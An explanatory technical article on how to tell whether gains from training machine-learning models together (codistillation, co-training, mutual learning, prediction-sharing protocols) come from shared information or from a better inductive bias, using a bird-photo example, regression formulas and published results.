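# Information sharing or robustness: explaining gains when learners are trained together

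## Why can a gain from training learners together have more than one explanation?

Engineers usually train a machine-learning model alone, on one set of examples. They can also train several models side by side and let each see some of what the others have learned. When those models turn out better than a model trained alone, the shared information may be the reason, but the improvement could also have other causes.

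Suppose a museum has 10,000 photographs of birds, each labeled with a species, and wants a program that can name the bird in a new photograph. An engineer splits the photographs at random into two halves and trains an image classifier on each half. An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a probability for every label it knows. During training, each classifier also receives the other's probabilities for the photographs it is training on, and part of its score depends on matching them. On new photographs, each of these two classifiers names the right species 86% of the time, while a third, trained alone on one half, does so 80% of the time. The figures are invented, but the setup is close to real work on codistillation, in which two or more models are trained at the same time and partly rewarded for matching one another's predictions. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) tried this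 on large collections of text and images in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation*.

The six-point gain could have come about in at least two ways. Each classifier's partner had trained on 5,000 photographs that the classifier never saw, and the partner's predictions may have conveyed some of what those photographs contained. Or the need to agree with a partner may have kept each classifier from settling on quirks of its own half of the photographs, which would have helped even if the partner had seen no new ones. The same uncertainty applies to game-playing programs that pool their experience, language models trained in groups, and students who discuss a problem and afterwards all get it right.

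### What a learner takes from its data

A learner is any system that changes its behavior in response to data, such as a neural network, a program that learns by trial and error, or a person. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a large set of internal numbers, so that it makes fewer errors on its training examples. The museum wants the network to generalize, which means to succeed on cases outside the training data. Making few errors on the examples doesn't guarantee this, because a big enough network can memorize 5,000 labels and still do badly on the next photograph.

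Many different rules will fit the same examples. Suppose one half of the collection contains a dozen herons, and by chance all of them are standing in water. Both "gray bird with long legs and a dagger-shaped bill" and "bird standing in water" fit those photographs, so the learner needs something besides the data, called an inductive bias, to choose between them. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives the standard definition: an inductive bias is anything that causes a learner to prefer some hypotheses over others, and learning without one is impossible. "Bias" here does not imply unfairness. A good inductive bias tends to favor the rules that hold up on later examples.

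Engineers can improve the bias on purpose through regularization, which is any change to training that discourages a learner from fitting accidental features of its data. Weight decay, for instance, shrinks all the weights a little at each step, so weights stay large only for patterns that the data consistently support. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) treats regularization as one source of "soft" inductive bias, which favors some hypotheses without ruling any out.

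A poor bias may do no visible harm for a long time. If the museum's new photographs also show herons in water, the water rule will score well, but it will fail in winter, when the herons move to stubble fields. Such a difference between training and testing conditions is called a distribution shift.

Finally, an exchange is anything that passes between learners during training, whether examples, labels, predictions, weights, experience or criticism. The bird classifiers exchange soft predictions, the full set of probabilities. A partner learns more from "heron 0.70, egret 0.25" than from "heron" alone, because the probabilities also show that this heron looks rather like an egret.

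### The two explanations and their predictions

The information-sharing explanation is that the learner improved because the exchange gave it information from data it had not seen. The robustness explanation is that the interaction gave it a better inductive bias, so it generalizes better from the same information.

A standard result in learning theory, which Wilson uses to account for the generalization of neural networks, has a separate place for each. Let h be a hypothesis, n the number of training examples, and P(h) a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the learner favors h before it sees those examples. If the error on each case is either 0 or 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

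$$\text{error on new cases} \;\le\; \text{error on training cases} + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

More data raises n, and a better bias raises P(h) for the hypotheses that fit. Take 5,000 photographs, δ = 0.05, and a good rule that the learner favors so little that P(h) is 2 to the power −1000. The square-root term comes to about 0.26. With all 10,000 photographs it falls to about 0.19. But it also falls to 0.19 with the original 5,000 if the weight on the good rule rises to about 2 to the power −498. Someone who sees only the improved figure cannot tell which change produced it. (The formula gives a ceiling on the error and no forecast of it, and it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. It is silent about herons in stubble fields.)

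The weights P(h) must not depend on the learner's own n examples, but they can depend on anything else, including somebody else's photographs. Information from data the learner has not seen can therefore reach it as a better bias. Caruana, for example, trained one network on several related tasks and regarded the training signals for the extra tasks as an inductive bias for the main one. If every such case counted as robustness, we could not distinguish the two explanations. A better bias therefore counts as information sharing if the learner could have acquired it only through photographs it had not seen, and as robustness if the interaction would have produced it anyway.

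Stated like this, the explanations come apart under experiment, though not equally well under every experiment.

| Change to the bird experiment | If information sharing is the whole cause | If robustness is the whole cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers train on the same half | The gain over a solo classifier on that half disappears | The gain remains |
| A solo classifier trains on both halves | It does at least as well as either member of the pair | The pair wins only if its better bias is worth more than 5,000 extra photographs |
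| The partner drops out midway through training | The remaining classifier learns nothing more about the other half and may forget some of what it received | The remaining classifier may start to fit the accidents of its own half again |

The cleanest of these controls is the same-data control, which gives both learners identical examples. Neither learner can then provide information about photographs the other hasn't seen, so any remaining gain must have another cause. The pooled-data control, which gives one learner all 10,000 photographs, is conclusive only if the pair does better. Predictions are a lossy summary of the photographs behind them, so a pair that beats a well-trained solo classifier with all the photographs must owe its lead to something besides information. A pair that loses to that classifier may still have had a better bias, but one that helped less than doubling the data.

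Removing the partner midway through training is a weak test of which explanation is right, because both allow for some decline afterwards. Removing it after training tests whether the learner itself improved. Under both explanations, the improvement is in the learner's own weights, so it should persist when the learner works alone. If it disappears, the measured gain came from combining the two classifiers' votes, and neither classifier had improved.

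### Other causes that a study must exclude

A gain that survives the same-data control may come from extra computation rather than robustness. Training two classifiers takes about twice as much computation as training one, and a solo classifier might also have improved with the extra computation. Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*, found that two codistilled models performed about as well as a single model that had the same total number of processors. The same problem arises with language models that answer questions in groups. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model matches or beats a group when both may produce the same amount of reasoning text, and *PACE* (2026) lists several other audits from the same year with similar results. Those comparisons concern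 answering questions rather than training, but in both cases a fair comparison gives the single model as much computation as the group.

The effect of extra computation can also be hard to separate from the benefit under study. In *Learning better together*, Bourgne, Soldano and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2010) found that a group of simple programs learned difficult logical rules better than one program that received the same examples, so extra data cannot explain the gain. They attribute it partly to the choice of counterexamples that the programs sent one another, but mostly to a wider search through the possible rules. A wider search takes more computation, and a single program might have been made to do it too.

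Training a pair also gives researchers two models to choose from, and picking the better one raises the expected score even if the two exchange no information. If a classifier's scores across repeated runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the better of two runs will on average score 0.56 points above the mean. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) shows that the expected best result rises with the number of runs, so the best score from several runs is not comparable to the score from a single run. The effect depends on how much randomness training involves. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers nearly 2,000 datasets, picking the best of 5 random starts inflated the score of random forests (a method that averages many randomized decision trees) by 0.012 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores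 1. With 100 starts, the inflation was 0.026. For logistic regression, whose training involved no randomness, it was zero. A study can avoid this bias by reporting the pair's average or by naming in advance which member will count.

A gain can also come from uneven tuning, because people who propose a new training method tend to tune it carefully and run the old method on whatever settings they have. Research on optimizers, the procedures that update a network's weights, shows how much this can matter. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined new optimizers whose inventors had reported training 1.4 to 2 times faster than the usual one. Against a well-tuned baseline, the speedup was only about 1.1 times for the largest models tested, and adjusting a single setting of a common baseline could by itself double the speed. Xin (2026),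 in *Tune the Baseline First*, found that about 90% of the reported gain from a new form of weight decay disappeared at small scale once both methods were tuned, though the rest was real. A gain attributed to exchange between learners might well be partly real and partly due to tuning too. Giving the pair and the solo learner identical settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since Sodhani and colleagues had to reduce other regularization before codistillation performed well.

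The last rival explanation is that one partner is stronger. If one classifier is larger or has trained for longer, the weaker one may improve by learning from it. Engineers use this effect deliberately in distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce the predictions of a finished teacher model. A stronger teacher doesn't always help, though. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that beyond some point a better teacher can produce a worse student. A partner with earlier training is a particular problem for the same-data control, because it brings information from its earlier data even when both learners are given the same photographs.

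### Why the answer matters

If the six points came from photographs a learner had not seen, the museum could have gained them by pooling the collection. Exchange would then be a way to share information from the data, which is useful when the data itself cannot move, as when several parties may not show each other their records. But it would offer nothing beyond what a larger collection would supply. The benefit should also shrink as each learner's own data grows, because the partner has less to add. Busbridge and colleagues found this pattern in distillation, where a model with enough data or computation of its own did no better with a teacher than with ordinary training.

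A better inductive bias should still help when there is no new data. This matters to builders of language models because training is outgrowing the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for training grows fourfold. Holding the text fixed, they combined stronger regularization, larger models and the averaging of separately trained models, and estimated that an ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. Their result shows that a great deal can be gained from existing data, but it is not evidence for exchange, because the models exchanged nothing during training.

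A gain that shrinks with more data is still weak evidence of information sharing. In the formula above, n divides the whole expression under the root, including the part that depends on P(h), so a better bias also matters less as examples accumulate. Distribution shift is a partial exception, because another 5,000 photographs of herons in water will not correct the water rule, but a better bias might. Only the prediction about identical data separates the explanations.

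Both explanations can be true of the same pair. Sodhani and colleagues describe codistillation as a way to share information and also observe that it acts as a regularizer. Busbridge and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on why distillation works, and the candidates include information in the soft predictions, regularization and noise reduction. Extra data can also make a learner robust. If the other half of the museum's collection has herons in fields, information about them will weaken the classifier's reliance on water, and it will classify winter images better entirely because of that information. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) similarly reports that combining models from parties with different data gave some protection against shifts that badly hurt a model trained on one party's uniform data. Success under a distribution shift is therefore not enough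 to establish the robustness explanation, even though such success is called robustness.

So the useful question is usually how much each cause contributes. Suppose that two classifiers trained together on the same half of the bird collection reach 82%, against 80% for the solo classifier. If computation, selection, tuning and partner strength are all equal, two of the original six points don't depend on the partner having different photographs, and the other four appear only when the halves differ. Now suppose that with all 10,000 photographs, a solo classifier reaches 87% and a pair reaches 88%. Training together then adds two points with 5,000 photographs but one point with 10,000, so any estimate of the share due to robustness applies only to the amount of data used to measure it.

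## How much should extra data alone improve a learner?

To divide a gain between information sharing and robustness, a researcher must first predict how well the learner would have done if the exchange had provided only the partner's data. The prediction comes from a learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples. The researcher measures this curve by training the same model from scratch on samples of increasing size and testing each version on the same new cases.

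### Stating a gain in examples

A learning curve shows what error to expect from a given number of examples. It also shows how many examples a solo learner would need to reach a given error, so a researcher can state a gain in examples instead of percentage points. Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did this for language models that had trained on ordinary text before they trained on Python code. They asked how much additional Python a model of the same size, trained on Python alone, would have needed to predict code equally well, and called that amount the "effective data transferred". *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) applies the same idea to forecasting. If N(ℓ) is the number of examples needed to reach error ℓ, then

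$$\text{examples saved} = N_{\text{without help}}(\ell) - N_{\text{with help}}(\ell)$$

Any kind of help to a learner can be measured by the number of extra training examples that would give the same improvement. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) reports that on MNLI, a standard test of language understanding, adding a written prompt to the model's input was worth about 3,500 extra training examples on average.

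In the museum example, a solo classifier scored 80% with 5,000 photographs and 87% with 10,000. Two classifiers trained together, each on a separate half of the 10,000, scored 86% each. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the sample size, a solo classifier would need about 9,060 photographs to reach 86%, so training together helped each classifier as much as about 4,060 extra photographs would have. Each classifier's partner had 5,000 photographs, so shared information alone could explain the whole gain, though this doesn't prove that it did.

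### A case with an exact answer

Engineers have to measure most learning curves, but they can calculate the one for linear regression from a formula. Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of input numbers, called features. Suppose there are 20 independent, normally distributed features, and the outcome equals a true weighted sum of them plus noise with variance 1. The learner uses least squares, which picks the weights that minimize the total squared error on the training examples.

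On a new case, the noise contributes an average squared error of 1, which no learner can remove. The rest, called excess error, comes from having the wrong weights. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, prove the classical result for d features, n examples and noise variance σ², provided that n is greater than d + 1:

$$\text{expected excess error} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

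To prove this, let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example. For given inputs, the errors in the estimated weights have mean zero and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. When the features are independent with variance 1, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over random samples is the identity matrix divided by n − d − 1. The excess error is σ² times the sum of this average matrix's d diagonal entries, which equals σ²d/(n − d − 1).

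| Training | Excess error | Examples a solo learner would need |
|---|---|---|
| One learner, 100 examples | 0.253 | 100 |
| Two learners with the same 100 examples, averaged | 0.253 | 100 |
| Two learners with separate sets of 100, averaged | 0.127 | 179 |
| One learner, 200 examples | 0.112 | 200 |

The two learners average by exchanging their 20 estimated weights and each adopting the mean. Because they trained on separate examples, their errors are independent and partly cancel, which halves the excess error from 0.253 to 0.127. This reduction of 0.127 is about 90% of the 0.141 that pooling all 200 examples would have achieved, even though the learners shared no examples.

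The formula also explains the missing tenth. It subtracts 21 from the sample size, once for the pooled learner but twice for two separate learners, which leaves the pair with 158 effective examples instead of 179. With five learners of 40 examples each, the subtraction would happen five times, and their average would have an excess error of 0.211, nearly double the pooled figure. Dobriban and Sheng (2018), in *Distributed linear regression by averaging*, analyze this loss for any number of learners and find that it matters much less for prediction than for estimating the weights, because the noise in the predicted outcomes is much larger than the loss. With the noise included, the error is 1.127 for the averaged pair and 1.112 for the pooled learner, so a study that measured only total error would have to detect a difference of 1.3%.

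When both learners have the same 100 examples, least squares gives them the same weights, so averaging the weights changes nothing. This depends on least squares having a single solution. Two neural networks trained on identical data from different random initial weights end up with different final weights, so averaging their predictions can reduce error without any new information.

A better inductive bias could produce almost the same improvement as the exchange. Suppose a learner trained alone on 100 examples is built to ignore nine features that are in fact irrelevant. It fits 11 weights instead of 20, and its excess error is 11/88, or 0.125, compared with 0.127 for the averaged pair.

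Real curves are usually less favorable than this one. According to *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019), Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case for regression. In simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov, the formula understated the error when samples were small and the inputs contained more extreme values.

### Data amplification

The averaged pair did better because its members' errors were independent, which can happen even when both learners have the same inputs. Suppose both learners have the same 100 inputs, but each outcome was measured twice and each learner received one of the measurements. If the noise in the two measurements is independent, averaging again gives 0.127, the same as with separate inputs. In a more general formula from Sudjianto and Burakov, averaging multiplies the excess error by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of noise.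 A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.190, and a correlation of 1 gives no gain. A same-data control therefore has to give both learners the same labels as well as the same inputs. If two people labeled the museum's photographs independently and each classifier learned from one person's labels, the classifiers would still have information to share.

In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* (1994), Caruana described this effect in a single network trained on several tasks. He called it data amplification, an increase in effective sample size from extra information in the training signals of related tasks. The tasks share a hidden layer, the internal units that turn raw inputs into features. If two tasks depend on the same feature and their labels have independent noise, the network can learn the feature better by averaging over both.

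Amplification can also occur without noise. Let A and F be true-or-false features, where A is easy to compute and F is hard. One task is to predict "A or F", and the other is to predict "not-A or F". When A is true, the first task's label is true whatever F is, so it gives no information about F, but the second task's label reveals F. When A is false, the roles are reversed. If A is true in half of 100 examples, labels for one task reveal F in 50 of them, and labels for both tasks reveal it in all 100. Caruana calls this form of amplification "blocking", and his experiments indicated that networks learn shared features better this way.

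Caruana tested the approach by training networks to predict steering direction from simulated road images, each a single line of 32 pixels. A network also trained on eight other tasks, such as locating the edges of the road, had a steering error of 0.058. The best network trained on steering alone had an error of 0.069, or 19% more, even though Caruana chose it from several runs and sizes and did not tune the size of the multitask network. The extra tasks added labels to each image but no new images. But the gain can't all be credited to amplification, because Caruana identified five mechanisms and couldn't tell how much each contributed on a real problem.

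One of the five mechanisms, which Caruana called representation bias, is closer to the robustness explanation. Networks trained on the same task from different random starts reach different solutions. Caruana built two artificial tasks with one solution in common and found that a network trained on both usually reached the shared one. He noted that this bias can affect learning even with infinite data, whereas the other mechanisms help only when data is limited. He conjectured that shared solutions generalize better, but his experiments showed only that joint training favors them.

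### When the learners hold different features

So far the learners have had different examples or different labels. They can also have different features of the same examples, as when one hospital department holds patients' CT scans and another holds the physicians' notes. The natural benchmark is then a learner that sees both sets of features. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that two parties can approach that benchmark by exchanging only predictions.

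Call the parties Alice and Bob. During training both know the outcomes, which lie between 0 and 1, and they proceed as follows:

1. Bob fits a model to his own features and sends Alice its prediction for every training case, rounded to a multiple of 1/m.
2. Alice sorts the cases into groups that received the same prediction from Bob. In each group she fits models to her own features until further fitting stops helping.
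3. Where her model lowers a group's average squared error by more than 1/m², she uses it. Elsewhere she adopts Bob's prediction. She then sends her predictions to Bob.
4. Bob does the same with the groups that Alice's predictions define, and they take turns until a round changes nothing.

Collina and colleagues prove that this takes at most m² rounds. For a new patient, Alice and Bob replay the conversation using the models they saved from each round.

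Two learners can agree without having combined what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a random bit, and the outcome is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Alone, each can only give a probability of one half that the outcome is 1. Their predictions already agree, so Alice and Bob stop, although with both bits they could have predicted every outcome with certainty.

The theory excludes such cases with a "weak learning" assumption. Suppose that some model of the joint features beats the best constant prediction by γ, measured in average squared error. Then some model available to Alice alone, or to Bob alone, must beat it by at least w(γ), a smaller but positive amount. This has to hold for every possible distribution of cases. For linear models whose outputs (before adding a constant) stay between −C and C, with C at least 1/2, it holds with

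$$w(\gamma)=\frac{\gamma^2}{16C^2}$$

The guarantee follows from what must be true when the conversation stops. Take all the cases on which the agreed prediction is, say, 0.3. Alice can't improve much on 0.3 with her features, or she would have done so, and neither can Bob. By the weak-learning assumption, no joint model can improve on it much either. Adding up the groups gives

$$\text{final error} \le \text{error of the best joint model} + 2\,w^{-1}\!\left(\frac{3}{m}\right)$$

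on the training cases, and a further theorem extends the result to new cases if the sample is large enough. Collina and colleagues also give a version for cases that arrive one at a time in any order, even one chosen by an adversary.

The bound is very loose as a practical forecast. For linear models with C = 1, guaranteeing a final error within 0.1 of the benchmark takes m = 19,200, which allows for as many as 369 million rounds. Real conversations might end far sooner, but Collina and colleagues leave experiments to future work. The benchmark is also limited, because their result for linear models extends to sums of one function of Alice's features and one of Bob's, but not to rules in which the meaning of one party's feature depends on the other's.

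The conversation has to run in both directions. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) study learners that pass predictions forward along a network and give an example of how this can fail. Let Alice's feature x₁ and the outcome y be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Bob's feature be x₂ = y − x₁. Together the features determine the outcome, since y = x₁ + x₂. But x₁ alone doesn't help predict y, so Alice's best prediction is always 0. If she goes first, Bob learns nothing from her, and his squared error can't fall below 1/2. If Bob goes first, his best prediction is x₂/2, which Alice can double and add to x₁ to get y exactly. Collina and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, in some problems, no formula for combining the two parties' solo predictions can match the joint model.

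Kearns and colleagues show that longer chains of learners help when every feature recurs often enough along the chain. Adding more learners side by side may not help. If each learner sees one feature, some problems that a linear model could solve perfectly leave every network of depth D with an error of at least 1/(D + 1), however many learners it contains.

In Collina and colleagues' protocol, the gain comes from an unusual kind of information sharing, because neither party becomes a better predictor alone. Bob's saved models need Alice's messages as input, and without them he has roughly the model he started with. Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference*, treat sharing during training and on new cases as separate choices for competing firms, and find that either one alone can be the better arrangement. A study of learners trained together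 can separate the effects of the two by testing each learner without its partner.

### Where the accounting breaks down

Some messages produce a gain that no number of extra examples could match. With only x₁, Alice's squared error stays at 1 however many labeled examples she gets, but Bob's messages reduce it to 0. In such a case, the right comparison is a learner with the joint features.

Even when the features are the same, a partner's prediction can help a learner as much as several labels. In the earlier regression with 20 features and 100 examples, if a well-informed partner supplies targets with noise variance 0.25 instead of outcomes with noise variance 1, the excess error falls to 0.063. A learner using ordinary outcomes would need 337 examples to match that. But the advantage has to come from data the learner hasn't seen. A least-squares partner trained on the same 100 examples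 would also supply smooth predictions, but a learner that fitted them would recover exactly the weights it could have computed itself.

A partner's errors carry over too, and collecting more cases doesn't remove them. If the partner is systematically wrong by an amount that adds 0.05 to the squared error, then by Sudjianto and Burakov's formulas it is better to train on the partner's targets below 321 examples and on real outcomes above that. They saw the same limit when predicting which of 231,521 credit card complaints ended in monetary relief. A model trained on a teacher's probabilities had the same decision cost as the teacher, while one trained on actual outcomes had a decision cost 8% lower. The value of an exchange, measured in examples, can therefore be large at one sample size and negative at another.

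Flattening curves cause another difficulty, because a small difference in error can correspond to a huge number of examples. In the regression, lowering the error by 0.001 is equivalent to adding about a third of an example for a learner that has 100, about 50 examples for one that has 1,000, and about 9,900 for one that has 10,000. Ordinary variation between runs could easily change the error by that much. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) shows how uncertain fitted curves can be. It fits 492 learning curves for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and estimates how many examples each probe needs for half of its eventual improvement. Sixty-eight curves were flat and had no such number. For 143 of the other 424, the 95% interval for the estimate spanned more than a factor of ten.

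A curve measured on one learner may also be wrong for another. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times a language model should repeat a limited body of text during training. On all twelve bodies of text, the best of the tested counts was 48 for the smaller of two models and 32 for the larger. Curves fitted to the smaller model did not predict this difference, even when they closely fitted that model's own results. To express a pair's gain as a number of examples, a study should therefore measure the curve on a solo learner of the same size with the same training settings.

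Finally, a learning curve treats examples as interchangeable because each point on it comes from a random sample, but the partner's data may be very different from a random sample. Its 5,000 photographs may help only as much as a few hundred new ones if they show the same birds seconds after the learner's own photographs. But if they include the only herons in stubble fields, they may help more on winter photographs than any number of extra summer ones. The pooled-data control avoids this problem by training a solo learner on the data that the pair actually used, so it gives a better forecast than a curve extrapolated from one learner's half.

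## How can agreement between learners improve generalization without new labels?

A partner can also help when it has no extra data. Many wrong rules fit a learner's examples by accident, but two different learners will rarely pick wrong rules that match. Making them agree therefore eliminates many accidental rules and, with luck, keeps the true one. Comparing their predictions requires inputs, but not labels. This is the strongest argument for the robustness explanation, and it depends heavily on how the learners differ.

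### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, turned the idea into an algorithm. They wanted a program to recognize course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. Each page had two descriptions, or "views": the words on the page itself, and the words in the links that pointed to it. The program started with labels for only 12 pages, three of them course pages, and had another 776 pages without labels. Co-training then went as follows:

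1. Train one classifier on the page words and another on the link words, using the labeled pages.
2. From a pool of 75 unlabeled pages, let each classifier pick the page it most confidently considers a course page and the three it most confidently considers something else.
3. Add the chosen pages to the labeled set, with the labels that the classifiers gave them, and refill the pool.
4. Repeat 30 times.

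The error rates below are averages over five random splits of the data. A program that labeled no page as a course page would have an error rate of 22%.

| Training | Page words | Link words | Both classifiers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labeled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

The comparison is not a fair test of exchange, because the classifiers in the first row never received the 776 unlabeled pages. Even without labels, pages provide information about which words tend to occur together. A fair test would give a solo learner the same pages. It could, for instance, use self-training, which means labeling the pages it is most confident about and training on those labels. The page-word classifier also learned from labels based on link text it could not see, so part of its gain came from information sharing. Blum and Mitchell wanted further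 experiments to find out what caused the improvement.

Their theory explains why such a procedure can work. Suppose the link-word classifier is right 70% of the time and that, among pages with the same true label, the link words are independent of the page words. Among those pages, its mistakes are then unrelated to the page words. For the page-word classifier, this is like training on correct labels with some flipped at random, and the effect of random flips averages out over enough pages. Blum and Mitchell proved that under this condition, called conditional independence, a weak first predictor and enough unlabeled pages can produce a classifier of any desired accuracy, provided that the classification rules can be learned from randomly mislabeled examples. If the two views are instead identical, the classifiers may learn nothing from the unlabeled pages.

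### Counting the rules that survive

A simple count shows how agreement can replace labels. Suppose that a learner has H hypotheses, one of them correct, and picks any that fits all m labeled examples. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε fits them all with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such hypothesis survives is therefore below H·e^(−εm), and it falls to δ or less when

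$$m=\frac{\ln H+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\varepsilon}$$

Two learners with 1,000 hypotheses each can form a million pairs. If a pair counts as wrong whenever either member is wrong, the formula gives about 168 labels for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Suppose the learners compare predictions on unlabeled inputs and only 10 pairs agree on all of them. If the true pair is among those 10, the learners only need labels to choose among them, and about 53 are enough.

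Balcan and Blum (2009) prove a general theorem of this kind in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*. They divide the permitted risk δ between the unlabeled and labeled steps, which raises the two figures to about 175 unlabeled inputs and 60 labeled examples. By their theorem, that many unlabeled inputs are enough to eliminate every pair that disagrees on more than 10% of all cases.

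The drop from 168 to 53 labels overstates the benefit, because one could train a single learner instead of a pair. By the same formula, a single learner with 1,000 hypotheses needs about 99 labels, so working with a partner saves about 46. The saving could be smaller still if the single learner also uses the unlabeled inputs, for instance by preferring rules whose boundaries do not cut through dense clusters of inputs.

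The learners need fewer labels because they differ from each other. If both have the same 1,000 hypotheses and receive the same inputs, every hypothesis agrees with its own copy. At least 1,000 pairs then remain, however many unlabeled inputs there are, and the formula never gives fewer than the solo learner's 99 labels. If the hypotheses in mismatched pairs instead agreed only as often as two coin flips, 17 inputs with yes-or-no answers would cut a million pairs to about eight.

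Learners can differ because they have different views, but Balcan and Blum also describe two learners that see exactly the same inputs, so neither has information that the other lacks. One chooses among linear rules and the other among decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If such a pair beats a solo learner given the same labeled and unlabeled inputs and the same computation, the gain fits the robustness explanation much better than a gain from co-training on two views does.

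This works only if the true pair is among the survivors. Some course pages have links that contain no information about a course, so even the best page-word rule and the best link-word rule will sometimes disagree. A test that allows no disagreement would then discard the true pair, and the learner would have to use the labels to choose among 10 wrong ones. Balcan and Blum instead keep every pair whose rules disagree at most slightly more often than the true pair's do. This leaves more candidates, and in the example it raises the sufficient number of unlabeled inputs from about 175 to about 3,640. They also point out that a mistaken belief about agreement can make unlabeled data harmful, because the learner then tries the wrong candidates first. The learner can limit the harm by alternating between the order based on agreement and the order it would have used otherwise.

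Two learners can agree perfectly and still both be wrong. Blum and Mitchell note that, under conditional independence, four pairs of classifiers always agree: the true pair, its exact opposite, the pair that always answers yes and the pair that always answers no. Identifying the true pair requires labels, or at least an initial leaning toward the truth.

### A penalty on disagreement

Learners with endless possible hypotheses can't list the pairs that agree. Engineers can instead add a penalty for disagreement to the quantity that training minimizes. Sridharan and Kakade, in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, analyze this version:

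$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\hat E_S[\ell(f_1(x_1),y)]+\hat E_S[\ell(f_2(x_2),y)]\Big)+\lambda\|f_1\|^2+\lambda\|f_2\|^2+\lambda_{co}\,\hat E_U\big[(f_1(x_1)-f_2(x_2))^2\big]$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two predictors, x₁ and x₂ are their views of an input, and y is the label. The first part averages the prediction error ℓ over the labeled examples S. The next two terms are ordinary regularization. The last term is the average squared disagreement over the unlabeled inputs U, weighted by λ_co. When λ_co = 0, the predictors train separately.

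A stronger penalty on disagreement makes both predictors less sensitive to chance patterns in the labeled sample, but it can also push them away from good predictors that happen to disagree. The right strength depends on how redundant the views are. Let ε_info be an upper bound on how much information either view adds about the label once the other is known. Sridharan and Kakade show that a suitable penalty weight λ_co is on the order of 1/√ε_info, so if the views are perfectly redundant, the penalty can be arbitrarily strong.

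Encouraging agreement can hurt when the learners' features determine the outcome only in combination, as Alice's x₁ and Bob's x₂ = y − x₁ do. Their linear predictors can always agree only if both are constant, so a very strong penalty on disagreement would raise Bob's squared error from the 1/2 he can reach alone back to 1. Agreement helps when each learner could have found the answer alone, whereas information sharing helps most when they couldn't.

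The views must also not be too similar. Rosenberg and Bartlett (2007), in *The Rademacher Complexity of Co-Regularized Kernel Classes*, proved that how much the penalty for disagreement narrows the set of possible predictors depends on the distance between the views. In their experiments, performance improved more when the set narrowed more.

*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) calculates how much disagreement is enough for classifiers to improve by labeling inputs for each other. If they never disagree, each receives the labels it would have given itself, and co-training becomes self-training. A classifier is guaranteed to improve in the first round if, once updated, it disagrees with its partner on a share of inputs greater than the partner's error rate plus half of its own initial error rate. For two classifiers that both start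 with 12% error, this threshold is 18%. Over further rounds, the disagreement and the error rates both level off, which explains why co-training eventually stops helping.

### Networks that match each other's predictions

In 2017 Ying Zhang and colleagues applied a disagreement penalty to neural networks under the name deep mutual learning. Two networks start from different random weights and train on the same labeled images, with no unlabeled inputs. If p₁ and p₂ are their predicted probabilities, the first network minimizes

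$$-\log p_1(y\mid x)+\sum_k p_2(k\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_2(k\mid x)}{p_1(k\mid x)}$$

and the second does the same with the roles reversed. The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the networks give every label k the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart.

In a comparison by Song and Chai in *Collaborative Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, a ResNet-32 network trained alone had an error rate of 31.01% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Two trained together by the original method, in which the networks take turns updating, had error rates of 29.25% and 28.81%. When Song and Chai updated both networks at once, the error rates were 27.64% and 27.48%, compared with 30.52% for a network trained alone. These networks are tiny by current standards, but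 the result became the model for much later work on codistillation.

A partner's soft predictions might help only because they are softer than ordinary labels, regardless of their content. Label smoothing is a simple way to test this, since it moves a little probability from the correct label to all the others. In Song and Chai's experiments on the simpler CIFAR-10 collection, smoothing raised ResNet-32's error slightly, from 6.66% to 6.83%, while training with a partner lowered it to 6.19%. They tried only one strength of smoothing, so tuning it might have given better results.

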